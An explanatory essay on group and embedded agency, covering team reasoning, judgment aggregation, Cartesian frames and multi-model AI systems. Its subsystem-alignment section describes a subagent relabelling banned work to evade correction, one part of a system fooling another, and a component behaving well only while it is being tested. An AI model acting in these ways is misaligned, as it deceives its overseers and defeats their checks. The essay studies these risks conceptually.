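This means the robot no longer maximizes a fixed weighted sum, but it still acts like a single agent. Critch and Russell show that its policy is optimal for one agent that is unsure which of two worlds it is in. In one world Alice's beliefs are correct and only her utility counts, and in the other the same is true of Bob. Seeing a red cake is evidence for Alice's world, so the agent gives more weight to her utility. The result holds even if nobody actually has this mixture of beliefs.

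The owners, though, are still two people with opposed interests. Once the robot has seen a red cake, Bob would be better off tearing up the agreement. Critch and Russell note that such contracts depend on the parties' willingness to uphold them after the bets are settled. They also assume that Alice and Bob know each other's beliefs and still disagree. In practice, Alice might wonder whether Bob had seen the baker buying green icing, and become less confident. If either of them is less than two-thirds confident, the bet is no longer better than splitting the cake.

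If no acceptable policy can be found, there may be no joint agent. *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning* (Critch, 2017), an earlier version of this work, discusses how partners in a couple might each get their own robot instead of sharing one, which could lead to "domestic disputes between domestic robots".

### Asking "what should we do?"

Alice and Bob have one robot to act for them. Most groups have to act through their members, and then even identical goals may not be enough. In the game of *Hi-Lo*, two players each choose Hi or Lo without communicating. Both get 2 if they both choose Hi, 1 if they both choose Lo, and 0 otherwise:

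| | Other player chooses Hi | Other player chooses Lo |
|---|---|---|
| **Hi** | 2 | 0 |
| **Lo** | 0 | 1 |

It seems obvious that both players should choose Hi, and in experiments nearly everyone does. Gold and Sugden (2007) point out in *Theories of Team Agency* that standard game theory can't explain why this choice is rational. A player who asks "what should I do?" needs to know what the other is likely to do. If the other chooses Hi with probability p, Hi is worth 2p and Lo is worth 1 − p, so Hi is better when p is more than one third. But the other player faces the same problem, so the first can't work out p just from knowing that she is rational. If each expects the other to choose Hi, both should choose Hi, and the same is true of Lo. Both pairs of choices are *Nash equilibria*, which means that neither player can do better by changing only their own choice. Winks and Kane were stuck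 in the worse equilibrium when both were set on the right channel.

Team reasoning, the idea that Bacharach illustrated with football, starts from a different question. If the players ask "what should *we* do?", they compare all four pairs of choices, find that (Hi, Hi) is best, and each do their part of it. Gold and Sugden set out the steps of the argument. A member of a group should do her part of a plan if it is common knowledge among the members that:

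- each of them identifies with the group, meaning that they think of it as a single agent pursuing a single objective,
- each of them wants to achieve that objective as fully as possible, and
- the plan achieves it better than any other.

One might think that unselfishness would do the same job. Gold and Sugden show that it doesn't, using a prisoner's dilemma in which each player gets 8 if both cooperate and 6 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 10 and the cooperator 0. Now make both players perfectly unselfish, so that each cares only about the average of their payoffs:

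| | Other player cooperates | Other player defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | 8 | 5 |
| **Defect** | 5 | 6 |

The players now have the same goal, but the game is another version of Hi-Lo. If each expects the other to defect, both will defect, because that is then the best each can do for the group. To guarantee cooperation, they also have to change who chooses. Gold and Sugden call this an *agency transformation*.

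Bacharach didn't think that people can simply decide to reason as a team. He thought it depends on whether they happen to see the situation as a problem "for us", much as one can see an ambiguous drawing as a duck or a rabbit. Suppose each player in the prisoner's dilemma sees it this way with probability ω, and otherwise defects. If those who see it as a problem "for us" cooperate, the average payoff is

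8ω² + 5 · 2ω(1 − ω) + 6(1 − ω)² = 6 − 2ω + 4ω².

This beats the 6 from always defecting only if ω is more than one half. So people who want the best for the group should still defect if they think others are unlikely enough to see things the same way. Bacharach used this kind of model to explain why 40 to 50 per cent of people typically cooperate when they play the game once, anonymously, for money.

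However, the experiments don't show that people reason as a team. Someone who expects the other player to choose at random will also pick Hi, because it is worth 1 on average and Lo is worth only 0.5. According to Gold and Sugden, most plausible theories of imperfect rationality also predict Hi. They argue for team reasoning because it makes Hi the rational choice without assuming that anyone is confused.

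That case depends on the players already identifying with the group. Gold and Colman (2018), in *Team Reasoning and the Rational Choice of Payoff-Dominant Outcomes in Games*, argue that it can be rational to choose Hi "given that an agent group identifies". Theorists disagree on whether players should identify with the group in the first place. The philosopher Susan Hurley thought that people should survey the possible units of agency and ask which one ought to act. Bacharach's theory doesn't allow for such a choice, since a goal always belongs to some agent, and there is no neutral goal by which to choose between agents.

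An observer can describe a match in terms of players or teams and switch between the two descriptions. Gold and Sugden argue that a person deciding what to do can't treat herself as an agent in her own right and as part of a larger agent at the same time. Her reasoning includes a premise about which agent is choosing, and a different premise can lead to a different action.

### Three judges and one verdict

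Even a group that acts together can fail to hold a consistent view of the world. Pettit (2003), in *Groups with Minds of Their Own*, discusses a court that must find a defendant liable if and only if his negligence caused the harm and he had a duty of care towards the victim. The three judges vote as follows:

| | Did he cause the harm? | Did he have a duty of care? | Is he liable? |
|---|---|---|---|
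| **Judge A** | yes | no | no |
| **Judge B** | no | yes | no |
| **Judge C** | yes | yes | yes |
| **Majority** | yes | yes | no |

Each judge is consistent, but the majority accepts both premises and rejects the conclusion that follows from them. The defendant is therefore found liable if the court votes on the premises and draws the conclusion from the results, but not if it votes only on liability. Legal scholars called this the doctrinal paradox. Pettit named the general problem the *discursive dilemma*, since it can arise in any group that gives reasons for its decisions.

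The conflict is fairly rare with three judges. Each can hold any of four positions on the two premises, which makes 4 × 4 × 4 = 64 combinations, and the majority contradicts itself in only six. A court that voted separately on every question could therefore look like a consistent reasoner for some time.

The group can't be sure of remaining one agent. Mongin (2018) recounts in *Judgment Aggregation* how Christian List and Pettit turned the dilemma into an impossibility theorem, the first of many. Roughly, the theorem covers any rule that accepts whatever consistent views the members might have, gives every member equal influence, and settles each question in the same way from the votes on that question alone. When a group faces logically connected questions like the court's, no such rule can always give it a complete and consistent set of judgements. Majority voting is such a rule, so it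 must sometimes produce inconsistent judgements.

### The case for group agents

Pettit argues that any group with a lasting purpose will eventually have to deal with inconsistency among its decisions. He imagines a political party whose members vote in March against raising taxes, in June for more defence spending, and in September for more spending on everything else. Every member may have a consistent view of how to balance the budget, while the party has promised to spend more without raising taxes to pay for it. If the party let every vote stand, it would become a laughing stock and couldn't pursue any policy effectively. To be taken seriously, it must sometimes let its past decisions settle a new question, whatever its members now think.

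A group that regularly does this forms judgements, keeps them consistent over time and acts on them. Pettit claims that we expect the same of anything with beliefs and intentions, and that we have no good reason to deny that the group has them. He concedes that the group is an unusual kind of agent. It can see and remember things only through its members, and it has views only on the matters it was set up to deal with.

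The individualist objection, which Pettit takes from the philosopher Anthony Quinton, is that talk of a group's beliefs is just shorthand for its members' beliefs. On this view, saying that the working class is determined to resist a law means only that most workers are, and counting the class as an agent as well would count the same minds twice.

Pettit replies that a group can reach a judgement that none of its members holds. For example, three owners of a company might have to decide whether to give up a pay rise to buy safety equipment. They agree to do so only if the danger is serious, the equipment would work and they can all afford it. Each owner rejects a different condition, so all three oppose the purchase. But each condition has a two-to-one majority, so if they vote on the conditions, the company buys the equipment. As Moen summarizes it, defenders of group agency argue from such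 cases that the judgements must belong to the group itself, since few or none of its members hold them. The company couldn't exist without its owners, but one can't infer its view on the purchase from theirs. List and Pettit add that two groups whose members have identical views can reach different judgements because they use different procedures.

An individualist can accept all of this and still explain the purchase by the three owners' views and the rule for combining them, without appealing to a group mind. A defender of group agency can answer that we could explain a person's actions by her neurons in the same way, leaving out her mind. It is more useful to ask whether treating the group as an agent helps us explain and predict what it does, which many defenders of group agency accept as the test of agency.

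Critics have used that test against them by pointing out that members can vote strategically. Judge A believes that the defendant caused the harm but thinks he shouldn't be held liable. If the court votes on the premises, A can get the verdict he wants by voting "no" on causation as well. The court then declares that the defendant didn't cause the harm, although two of its three judges believe that he did. This would puzzle someone who treated the court as an agent weighing the evidence, but not someone who knew what A wanted. The example doesn't refute the case for groups whose members vote sincerely, but it suggests that following a consistent procedure isn't enough to make a group an agent if its members vote strategically.

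The dispute can partly be tested. *What Precedent Reveals About Group Agency* examines how later cases treat rulings in which the US Supreme Court faced a discursive dilemma. If later judges gave reasons that only a minority of the justices supported as much weight as reasons that a majority supported, that would favour a group mind. If they gave the minority's reasons less weight, that would favour reducing the court to its members. Either result would need careful interpretation, since later judges might follow the written opinion out of habit, without any view about whose opinion it was.

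### Rational members, irrational groups

The company and the court show that a group can reason well or badly independently of its members. *The Independence Thesis* (Mayo-Wilson, Zollman and Danks, 2011) defines a general version of this claim, that rational individuals can form irrational groups and irrational individuals can form rational ones.

Mayo-Wilson and colleagues study scientists in a network. Each scientist repeatedly chooses what to try, such as a treatment for a patient, and sees the results of her own choices and those of her neighbours. Suppose a good new treatment happens not to work for the first few patients. If every doctor sensibly drops it, nobody will discover how good it is. A doctor who stubbornly keeps using it would be a poor researcher on her own, but she provides the evidence that leads the others to try it again. Mayo-Wilson and colleagues prove that whether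 the independence thesis is true depends on how one measures success, so there are several theses, some true and some false.

In this model a group succeeds if its members do, and it has no options of its own. Garrabrant and colleagues suggest that Cartesian frames offer another approach. Once we combine the members into a larger agent with its own options, we can apply the same standard of rationality to the members and to the larger agent. If two Hi-Lo players each expect the other to choose Lo, each does best, given that expectation, by choosing Lo too. But the pair, judged as one agent with four options, has chosen an option worth 1 when it could have chosen one worth 2.

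The reverse case, a rational group with irrational members, is harder to establish. Two people who cooperate in the prisoner's dilemma look like an example, because each chooses an option that is worse for them whatever the other does, yet they get 8 each instead of the 6 they would get if neither cooperated. But if they were reasoning as a team, neither was irrational. Rich and Liu (2024), in *The Independence Thesis in Practice*, use research on cooperation to argue for scepticism about real examples of this kind.

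Rich and Liu's main case is the *information cascade*. Suppose people choose one after another between two restaurants, and each has a private hint about which is better that is right two times out of three. If the first two people follow their hints to the Greek restaurant, the third should join them even if her own hint favours the Thai, because two hints outweigh one. Everyone after her should do the same, so the whole queue ends up relying on two hints. When two such hints agree, they are wrong one time in five. If everyone followed their own hint instead, each person would be wrong one time in three, but after a hundred choices the more popular restaurant would almost certainly be the better one. Rich and Liu propose treating cascades as a problem of cooperation. On this view, someone who follows her own hint may be accepting a worse chance of a good dinner so that the people behind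 her can learn from her choice.

If they are right, we can't call the members irrational until we know which agent they were reasoning as. Either way, a group can act foolishly even if its members are clever, or sensibly even if some of them would do badly alone.

### Options, goals and procedures

The conditions in this section concern different features of a group. Whether the members' choices combine freely is a fact about its options. Harsanyi's theorem and Critch and Russell's changing weights describe its goals, or the goals of whatever acts for it. Team reasoning and the premise-based vote are procedures, though team reasoning also needs a shared objective. Here is how the examples compare:

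| | Joint options | Common goal | Joint procedure |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Two strangers at lunch** | yes | no | no |
| **Hi-Lo players who each guess** | yes | yes | no |
| **Hi-Lo players who reason as a team** | yes | yes | yes |
| **Alice, Bob and their robot** | yes | no, each wants the cake | yes, the agreed bet |
| **Court that votes on the premises** | yes | yes, if the judges vote sincerely | yes |

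We can't tell any of these cases apart by their joint options. The court's options factor with duplicates, because the judges' 64 combinations of votes produce only four possible sets of findings. But the strangers' lunch options would also factor with duplicates if we recorded less about their lunches.

A common goal is neither enough nor strictly necessary for several agents to make up one. The guessing players want the same thing and may still get stuck on Lo. Alice and Bob want opposite things once the cake arrives, but an agreement made beforehand lets one robot act for both. In each case the procedure for deciding matters more than a common goal, and it must still apply when a member would prefer a different result. Bob must accept losing a bet, and Judge A must accept a verdict he voted against. If Bob can grab half the cake whenever he loses, Alice has no reason to take the bet, and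 they go back to bargaining over each cake as it comes.

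## What follows for an agent that is part of the world it acts on?

Alice and Bob's agreement also depends on nobody tampering with the robot. Bob could reprogram it overnight or take out its battery when the cake turns out to be red. Standard models of rational choice leave out this possibility because they place the agent outside the world it acts on.

Demski and Garrabrant illustrate the standard picture with Alexei, who is playing a video game. He sees the game only on a screen and affects it only through a controller. He can hold in his head every game he might be playing, and he never has to think about his own brain, because nothing in the game can affect it. The best-known mathematical model of such an agent, Marcus Hutter's AIXI, considers every environment that a computer could simulate, but no computer could run AIXI itself.

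Emmy, by contrast, lives in the world she is trying to change, which makes her an *embedded agent*. She has no well-defined input or output channels, and she is smaller than her environment, so she can't store a complete model of it. She can think about herself and improve herself. She is made of the same kind of material as everything around her, so whatever can alter her surroundings can alter her too.

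### When the environment contains a copy

Since the world is bigger than Emmy, it may contain a copy of her. Demski and Garrabrant imagine two robots that run the same source code and have had the same experiences. They point out that whether one of them should choose as if she controlled both depends on how she draws the boundary around "yourself".

Suppose the robots play the prisoner's dilemma. With the boundary around one robot, her payoffs are:

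| | Other robot cooperates | Other robot defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | 2 | 0 |
| **Defect** | 3 | 1 |

Defecting is better in both columns. But if the robots are exact copies and nothing random affects them, they always do the same thing. If we draw the agent's boundary around both robots, the agent has only two options, "both cooperate", worth 2 to each robot, and "both defect", worth 1, so cooperating is better. As with Winks and Kane after they commit to the same channel, the robots' joint options aren't the full product of their separate choices.

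The 0 and the 3 in the table describe outcomes that can't happen if the robots are exact copies. Some decision theorists take this as a reason for each robot to choose as if it were choosing for both. Others reply that one robot's choice doesn't cause the other's, so each should compare its options while holding the other's choice fixed. Both sides can agree about the robots' code, so more information about the robots wouldn't end the dispute.

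### Choosing when you can predict yourself

A frame has a row for every option, including those the agent will never take. Filling in those rows is harder for an agent that can predict its own behaviour. Suppose Emmy can take a $5 note or a $10 note and cares only about money. If she is certain she will take the $10, she assigns probability zero to taking the $5. The usual formula for the expected value of an action divides by the probability of that action, so for the $5 it gives 0/0.

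Demski and Garrabrant describe a program for which this goes badly wrong. The program searches for a proof of a sentence of the form "if I take the $5, I get x, and if I take the $10, I get y". If it finds a proof in which x is greater than y, it takes the $5; otherwise it takes the $10. It receives whichever note it takes.

Let P be the sentence "if I take the $5, I get $5, and if I take the $10, I get nothing". Suppose P has a proof. Given enough time, the program finds the proof and takes the $5, which makes the first half of P true. The second half is also true, because the program didn't take the $10, and in logic an "if" statement with a false condition counts as true. So a proof of P would make P true, and the program can prove this about itself. According to *Löb's theorem*, a system that can prove that a proof of P would make P true can also prove P. The program therefore proves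 P and takes the $5. Giving the program more time doesn't help, because its reasoning contains no mistake.

In a Cartesian frame, the two rows would contain $5 and $10, and the difficulty would not appear because whoever wrote the frame had already worked out what each option leads to. Emmy has to work this out from inside the world, as part of deciding what to do.

### What Cartesian frames contribute

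Garrabrant developed Cartesian frames partly in response to these problems. The frames still separate the agent from its environment, but this separation is one of many ways to describe worlds that contain both. The agent also doesn't have to be an object that persists over time, so the frames can describe an agent that might lose control of itself.

Suppose Emmy is a household robot. Tonight she can lock the front door or leave it open, and tomorrow she can cook or clean. If a thief finds the door open, he will reprogram her to steal. If the worlds record only what the robot does tomorrow, her frame is:

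| | No thief | Thief comes |
|---|---|---|
| **Lock up, then cook** | cook | cook |
| **Lock up, then clean** | clean | clean |
| **Leave it open, then cook** | cook | steal |
| **Leave it open, then clean** | clean | steal |

If Emmy leaves the door open and the thief comes, her plans for tomorrow make no difference, just as the walker's umbrella policies made no difference when the meteor struck. The frame shows that she can protect her control over tomorrow by what she does tonight. It treats the reprogrammed robot as part of the environment. If the agent were instead defined as the machine, whatever program it runs, then stealing would be something the agent does. The theory can represent both descriptions, but it has no rule for deciding whether the robot that steals is still Emmy.

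Both descriptions also assume that there are choices. A deterministic physical law gives one future for each complete state of the present, so it provides no list of options. A trained neural network raises the same problem. Once its weights (the numbers that training adjusts) are fixed, each input produces one output, leaving aside any deliberate randomness. One could write a frame whose options are all the possible settings of the weights, but the network didn't choose its weights, since training set them. This also supports Shah's warning that the theory won't find the agents inside a neural network.

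### When a part has a goal of its own

Alexei can treat himself as an indivisible atom, but Emmy has parts, and their goals may conflict. Demski and Garrabrant use the term *subsystem alignment* for the problem of preventing such conflicts. In one of their examples, an agent that builds houses delegates the stairs to a subagent that cares only about stairs.

Say that a planner chooses the size of the hall and a stair-builder chooses the staircase. The numbers measure how good the house is:

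| | Modest staircase | Grand staircase |
|---|---|---|
| **Small hall** | 10 | 2 |
| **Large hall** | 7 | 6 |

If one agent makes both choices, it can get 10. If the stair-builder always chooses the grand staircase, the planner can get at most 6. The choices combine freely in both cases, so the pair has the same options. But "small hall, modest staircase" is an option for the pair only in the sense that the stair-builder could choose the modest staircase. A list of joint options overstates what a system will achieve if one of its parts wants something else.

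A part with its own goal also responds differently to correction. If the stair-builder were only a formula that made staircases too big, the planner could solve the problem by banning grand staircases. An agent that wanted grand staircases might respond to the ban by labelling them "modest". Demski and Garrabrant ask how a system can get a part to do a task rather than just convince the rest of the system that it is doing it. Unlike making a formula more accurate, making the agent cleverer might not improve the houses, because it might only get better at getting the staircases it wants.

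Another example, which they admit isn't very realistic, is an agent with one part that tries to form accurate beliefs and another that acts and uses those beliefs to judge how well it is doing. If the acting part becomes much more capable than the other, fooling the other part may be easier than doing well. A design that works only while its parts are about equally powerful isn't *robust to relative scale*.

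The stair-builder needs a limited goal that still depends on what stairs are for. If it had the planner's whole goal, it would be a second house-builder, and dividing up the work would not have made its task smaller. Designers may manage to set a suitable goal for parts they build deliberately. This is harder when a system solves a problem by searching through many possible solutions, because some of those solutions may themselves be agents. Demski and Garrabrant call the original search process a *base optimizer* and any optimizer it finds a *mesa-optimizer*. A search for something that makes good pizza might find something that likes kneading dough, and the two goals could agree in every case checked during the search. They compare this to evolution, in which natural selection favoured organisms that reproduced but produced people who want many other things and sometimes manipulate evolution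 itself.

Testing is less reassuring when the part being tested is an agent. An engineer can estimate how often a valve sticks by trying it many times, but a part that recognizes a test can behave well until the test is over and then fail when failure does the most damage. Observation can't always settle whether to trust a program, even if we don't assume it has goals. Suppose a program of a given length should print only 1s. To be sure from its output alone that it will never print a 0, you would have to wait until it had printed more 1s than any program of that length prints before its first 0. The number of 1s required grows faster than any computable function of the program's length.

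### Does agency depend on who is looking?

The boundary determines whether the stair-builder is a part of the agent or an opponent inside it, and how many robots Emmy controls. Abel and colleagues go further and claim that whether something is an agent at all is relative to a reference frame. They argue for this separately for each of their four conditions.

For the boundary, they cite an example from the computer scientist Nan Jiang, in which a learning program uses a neural network to process its observations. The agent can include the whole network and the program's random number generator, or only the network's last few layers. Quantities such as the best available policy can change with the boundary. For the source of action, they rely on Kenton and colleagues' own observation that the choice of variables affects which agents one finds, as with the thermometer and its blueprint.

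Their argument about goals uses *inverse reinforcement learning*, which tries to infer a system's goals from its behaviour. A goal that gives every outcome a reward of zero is consistent with any behaviour, since no other behaviour would have earned more. A more informative answer requires a principle that the behaviour doesn't supply, such as a preference for simple goals. On adaptation, they cite the engineer Lotfi Zadeh, who wrote in 1963 that every system is adaptive with respect to something.

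These examples don't support the whole conclusion. For instance, Abel and colleagues claim only that, in some cases, two plausible sets of variables give different answers about the source of action. Other systems might count as the source of their actions under every plausible set. The term "reference frame" also suggests a parallel with physics that may not hold. In physics, two observers who move steadily past each other measure different speeds for the same train, and neither measurement is better, because the laws of physics take the same form for both. Abel and colleagues don't show that boundaries around agents are equivalent in this way.

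Some boundaries give better predictions than others. The mathematics of frames allowed us to put Kane on a team with the defenders, but someone who grouped him that way would expect him to run away from the ball, while someone who grouped him with Winks would expect him to run towards it. If the pass and the run go to the same channel in 18 attacks out of 20, grouping Kane with Winks gives the right prediction 18 times, and grouping him with the defenders gives it twice. Abel and colleagues acknowledge that predictive power is one way to make Dennett's principle precise.

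Predictive accuracy won't always identify a single boundary. Those 20 attacks fit one planner with two bodies as well as they fit two players who reason as a team. Accuracy also can't be the only standard, because a perfect physical simulation of the match would predict every attack without mentioning any agents. We also have to compare how much information and effort each prediction takes. The best boundary may also depend on what one wants to know. A defender who wants to know where the pair will attack can treat them as one agent, but a manager thinking of selling Kane has to treat them as two in order to predict what Winks would do without him.

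*A Phylogeny of Agents* describes a fully automated AI company that one could view as a market, a system for making predictions or a single maximizer of utility. Depending on which view one takes, the company may count as aligned (roughly, pursuing the goals people intend) or misaligned. Both verdicts could be true if they concern different things. For example, every trade inside the company could be honest while the company as a whole drove its competitors out of business by polluting a river, and a regulator would need to know both facts.

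### Goals in one place and plans in another

So far each candidate has been a part that could plausibly be an agent by itself, or a whole made up of such parts. *Decomposing Agency: Capabilities without Desires*, an essay co-written by Owen Cotton-Barratt, considers systems that spread the ingredients of agency across different components. To make tea, a person needs a goal (a cup of tea), awareness of the situation (where the kettle is), the ability to plan (go downstairs and put it on) and the means to carry out the plan (hands and legs). One person usually supplies all four, but some familiar arrangements divide them:

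| | Goal | Awareness | Planning | Implementation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Client with a coach** | client | client | coach | client |
| **Patient following a doctor's advice at home** | patient | doctor | doctor | patient |
| **Executor of a will** | the person who died | executor | executor | executor |

We can divide them further. Suppose a woman leaves money in her will to keep a wood healthy. A surveyor reports on the trees, a consultant turns the reports into plans, and a contractor does the planting. None of the three cares about the wood, and the woman is dead. Yet if a disease kills the ash trees, the surveyor reports it, the consultant recommends oaks and the contractor plants them. The arrangement pursues a goal and adapts when conditions change, so we can reasonably treat it as an agent that wants a healthy wood. No single component is that agent, because the will contains the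 goal but can't act, and each of the three people would work just as well for someone who wanted a car park.

Factoring the arrangement's options wouldn't reveal how it works. The contractor carries out every physical action, so a list of actions would make him look like the whole agent. The will makes no choices, so it would be missing from the product, although changing one sentence in it would change everything the others do. The way information passes between the components, which the essay calls *scaffolding*, holds the arrangement together.

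It also isn't obvious where to draw the agent's boundary. Money achieves little until it pays for somebody's work, so we could treat the three contracts as purchases by a small agent or the three people as parts of a larger one. The larger boundary explains more about the wood, but the smaller one is more useful if the consultant is about to retire and the trustees have to replace her.

An agent can plan for a goal without having that goal. A homeowner can work out how a burglar would get into her house without wanting to burgle it. But a consultant whose brother owns a tree nursery might recommend more planting than the wood needs, which is the same problem as the stair-builder's. According to the essay, it may be hard to build strong general-purpose planners that don't also acquire some goals of their own.

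A system can do harm even if none of its components intends to. In the discussion of *Decomposing Agency*, one participant describes connecting a system that only answers questions to a device that acts on the answers, for example to keep some measure steady in content recommendation. With enough power, the combination could cause strange and harmful distortions, even though it would have no drive to preserve its own boundary and might know little about its situation. If that is right, looking only for things that maintain themselves, as in some accounts based on Markov blankets, would miss some dangerous systems.

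### Agents at every level

If components can make up an agent, and agents can make up a larger agent, one might want a theory that describes every level in the same way. In *Hierarchical Agency*, an edited conversation with the AI model Claude, the AI safety researcher Jan Kulveit sets out what such a theory would need. The whole and its parts should be the same type of mathematical object. A theory in which agents vote and produce a contract wouldn't meet this requirement, because a contract isn't an agent. The theory should also represent beliefs and goals, and allow them to differ between levels. For example, a company could aim to make its employees more loyal.

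Cartesian frames meet the requirement about types, because combining two players' frames gives another frame, but they don't meet the requirement about beliefs and goals. Kulveit sees more promise in *active inference*, a framework related to the free energy principle, because it tries to express everything as beliefs. He compares the present situation to the time before game theory, when generals and gamblers each understood conflict in their own way and no mathematics connected what they knew. He wants the theory to express ideas such as a whole being kind to its parts.

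Kulveit uses Dennett's test to decide whether a collection is an agent. It helps to think of an ant colony as trying to survive and protect its queen, but it doesn't help much to think of a crowd in a shopping centre as trying to do anything. The larger agent needn't be stronger than its members. A university's Tea Appreciation Society, for example, may have a little agency of its own, but far less than any of its members.

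Few people work on this. Shallow Review's *Aligning what?* estimates that the broader line of research, which includes Kulveit's work, has the equivalent of five to ten full-time researchers. It also lists Richard Ngo's proposal for a "scale-free" theory of intelligent agency, which would apply at every size. Ngo treats an agent as a coalition of cooperating subagents. To avoid an endless series of ever smaller agents, he accepts that the smallest ones are very simple. One might control picking up a cup, with a utility of 1 if it succeeds within the next second, 0 if it doesn't, and −10 if it knocks the cup over.

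Ngo thinks coalitions matter because a capable agent has to use ideas that don't fit neatly together. One part of a mind might produce a clever plan that another part can't follow, but the second part might still recognize that plans like it usually fail. Forcing both into a single set of concepts could lose that warning. A very strong chess program can do without such rules of thumb because it calculates so far ahead, but Ngo doesn't expect agents to plan that well in the real world for a long time.

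This is too narrow as a definition of agency, because a simple chess program that searches through possible moves and scores the resulting positions with a fixed formula pursues a goal quite effectively and has no obvious subagents. It is more plausible as a claim about advanced agents, but close cooperation can make the parts less important. A Portuguese man o' war is a colony of small organisms, some of which keep it afloat while others sting or digest prey. They cooperate so well that most people mistake the colony for a single jellyfish, and the mistake hardly affects predictions of where it will drift or what it will eat.

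A commenter on *Hierarchical Agency* thinks that a collection of agents is a very poor model of a single mind, even a human one, and that the idea is more popular with computer scientists than with neuroscientists. He expects early artificial general intelligence (AGI) to have separate components with different abilities and tendencies, but doesn't think it will help to call them agents. Kulveit disagrees and expects a composite model to work reasonably well for both human minds and early AGI. Neither proposes an experiment to settle the question.

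Subsystem alignment suggests that one might look for parts of an agent that have goals of their own. Suppose Alice keeps deciding to cook but ends up in a restaurant because she has forgotten to buy any food. Part of her may want to eat out, or she may just be bad at remembering to shop. If a shop starts delivering the ingredients every morning, a bad memory will no longer stop her from cooking, but a part that wanted to eat out would find some other way to get her to the restaurant, such as letting the food go off or inviting a friend who hates curry.

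## How many agents are there in an AI system built from many models?

An observer has to infer Alice's parts from what she does, whereas people who build an AI system out of several language models already know its components. They can still disagree about how many agents the system contains.

Suppose a law firm uses such a system to check contracts. For each contract, one model acts as an *orchestrator*, which divides the contract into pieces, gives the pieces to three helpers and combines their reports. The firm checks 50 contracts at once, and every orchestrator and helper runs on the same trained weights. A model can take in only a limited amount of text at a time, known as its *context*. When its context fills up, it saves some notes, restarts with an empty context and reads the notes back in. Say that each orchestrator and each helper does this once. The firm then has at least five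 candidates for the agent:

| Candidate | What it includes | How many the firm has |
|---|---|---|
| **Trained weights** | the numbers that turn a context into a reply | 1 |
| **Running instance** | the weights and one context | 400 |
| **Model with tools and memory** | successive instances, their saved notes, and tools such as email | 200 |
| **Orchestrator with its helpers** | everything working on one contract | 50 |
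| **Population** | everything the firm is running | 1 |

These candidates can do different things. The weights only fix a rule for replying, which does nothing until someone supplies a context. A running instance produces text, but it needs tools to send an email and saved notes to carry a plan past a restart. An orchestrator can also hand out work. The population can overload the firm's computers even if no single contract comes close.

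The candidate that matters depends on what one wants to explain. If the system always overlooks the same kind of clause, the fault is probably in the weights, and every instance will share it. If a helper found the clause but the orchestrator left it out of the summary, one has to look at how the group passed information along.

### Copies that share one policy

Ann and Ben each saw one bit and chose one bit. They could choose their policies separately, so they had 16 joint policies. Two copies of the same model in their place would have the same weights and instructions. If nothing random affected the copies, both would have to follow the same one of Ann's four policies, leaving only four joint policies.

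The restriction does no harm on Ann and Ben's task, since their best plan was for both to always choose 0. It matters when the copies have to do different things. Suppose two copies have to proofread two chapters, one each. If they receive identical inputs and nothing is random, they pick the same chapter every time. Telling them to pick different chapters doesn't help, and neither does using a more capable model, because both copies still respond in the same way.

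A role label in each copy's prompt solves this. If the labels are "copy 1" and "copy 2", both copies can follow the rule "take the chapter with your number".

With labels, the copies can also do everything that Ann and Ben could. A copy that sees a label and a bit has four possible inputs, so the two copies can share any of 2⁴ = 16 policies. Each policy specifies what copy 1 does with its bit and what copy 2 does with its own, so it matches exactly one of Ann and Ben's joint policies. Two agents that run on the same weights therefore don't necessarily have fewer joint options than two different people.

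Randomness is a poorer substitute. If two copies each toss a coin to choose between two chapters, they choose different ones half the time. If ten copies each pick one of ten chapters at random, the chance that every chapter gets a proofreader is 10!/10¹⁰, or about 1 in 2,800, although the copies can do better if they see the result and try again.

Instances in real systems seldom stay identical for long. Developers usually make a model's choice of words slightly random, and a small difference in wording can lead one instance to open a different file and learn something that another doesn't know. Their different histories then distinguish them, as labels would.

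### Do groups of language models coordinate?

*Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition* notes that when a group of models outperforms a single one, researchers often say the group is greater than the sum of its parts. Riedl tests for this with the guessing game described earlier, in which ten agents' numbers must add up to a hidden target.

The game is hard for agents that think alike. Suppose the target is 253. If all ten guess 26, the total is 260, which is too high. If they all move down to 25, the total is 250, which is too low, and they can go back and forth indefinitely. They would succeed if three guessed 26 and seven guessed 25, but they cannot discuss who should do which.

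Riedl first ran 7,150 groups of between 3 and 15 agents, all using OpenAI's GPT-4.1, and varied the *temperature*, which controls how random a model's output is. Each extra member lowered the odds of success by about 8 per cent. Raising the temperature from 0 to 1 increased the odds by about 50 per cent, which is consistent with randomness helping similar agents act differently from one another.

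He then ran 200 groups of ten with each of three prompts. One gave only the rules. Another also gave each agent a persona, including a name, an occupation and a personality. The third added an instruction to think about what the other agents might do. One of his measures of synergy is

S = I(Vₜ ; Vₜ₊₁) − Σₖ I(Xₖ,ₜ ; Vₜ₊₁).

Here Vₜ is the difference between the group's total and the target in round t, and Xₖ,ₜ is agent k's guess, adjusted for the target. I is *mutual information*, the amount by which knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. A positive score means that the group's error provides more information about its next error than the sum of the information from each guess taken separately.

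Only about 3.5 per cent of the groups had a statistically significant score on their own, fewer than the 5 per cent expected by chance. The evidence was much stronger when Riedl pooled the groups, and the typical score was above zero for all three prompts after he corrected for known biases. So the evidence for synergy comes from the groups taken together, and one couldn't use this measure to tell whether a particular group of ten had it.

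The choice of prompt changed how the groups behaved but made no significant difference to their success rate. The guesses of a typical trio of agents revealed almost nothing about the group's next error with the first two prompts, but gave some information about it with the third. The agents also settled into more distinct roles with the third prompt.

Groups did better when they had both synergy and redundancy (information that several agents duplicate), but neither predicted success on its own. Riedl also tested whether the third prompt improved performance by increasing synergy, but the result fell just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.053).

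He doesn't claim that ten agents play better than one. A single agent that named the total itself could find any number from 1 to 1,000 in at most ten guesses by halving the remaining range each time. The game is difficult only because its designer divided control of the total among ten agents.

### When one model can replace several

Comparisons between one agent and several are often unfair to the single agent. If five agents each reason for as long as the single agent does, they do five times as much reasoning in total. The extra reasoning could explain their better answers even if dividing the work contributes nothing.

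*Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning* (2026) removes this advantage by giving both sides the same budget of *thinking tokens*, the words and pieces of words that a model produces while reasoning before it answers. Using Qwen3, DeepSeek and Gemini models, the researchers compared a single agent with five kinds of group on two sets of questions that require combining several facts. The agents in a group either worked in sequence, debated, formed an ensemble, took different roles in parallel, or worked on different parts of the question in parallel. The single agent consistently did as well as the groups or better, unless something sufficiently impaired its use of the context.

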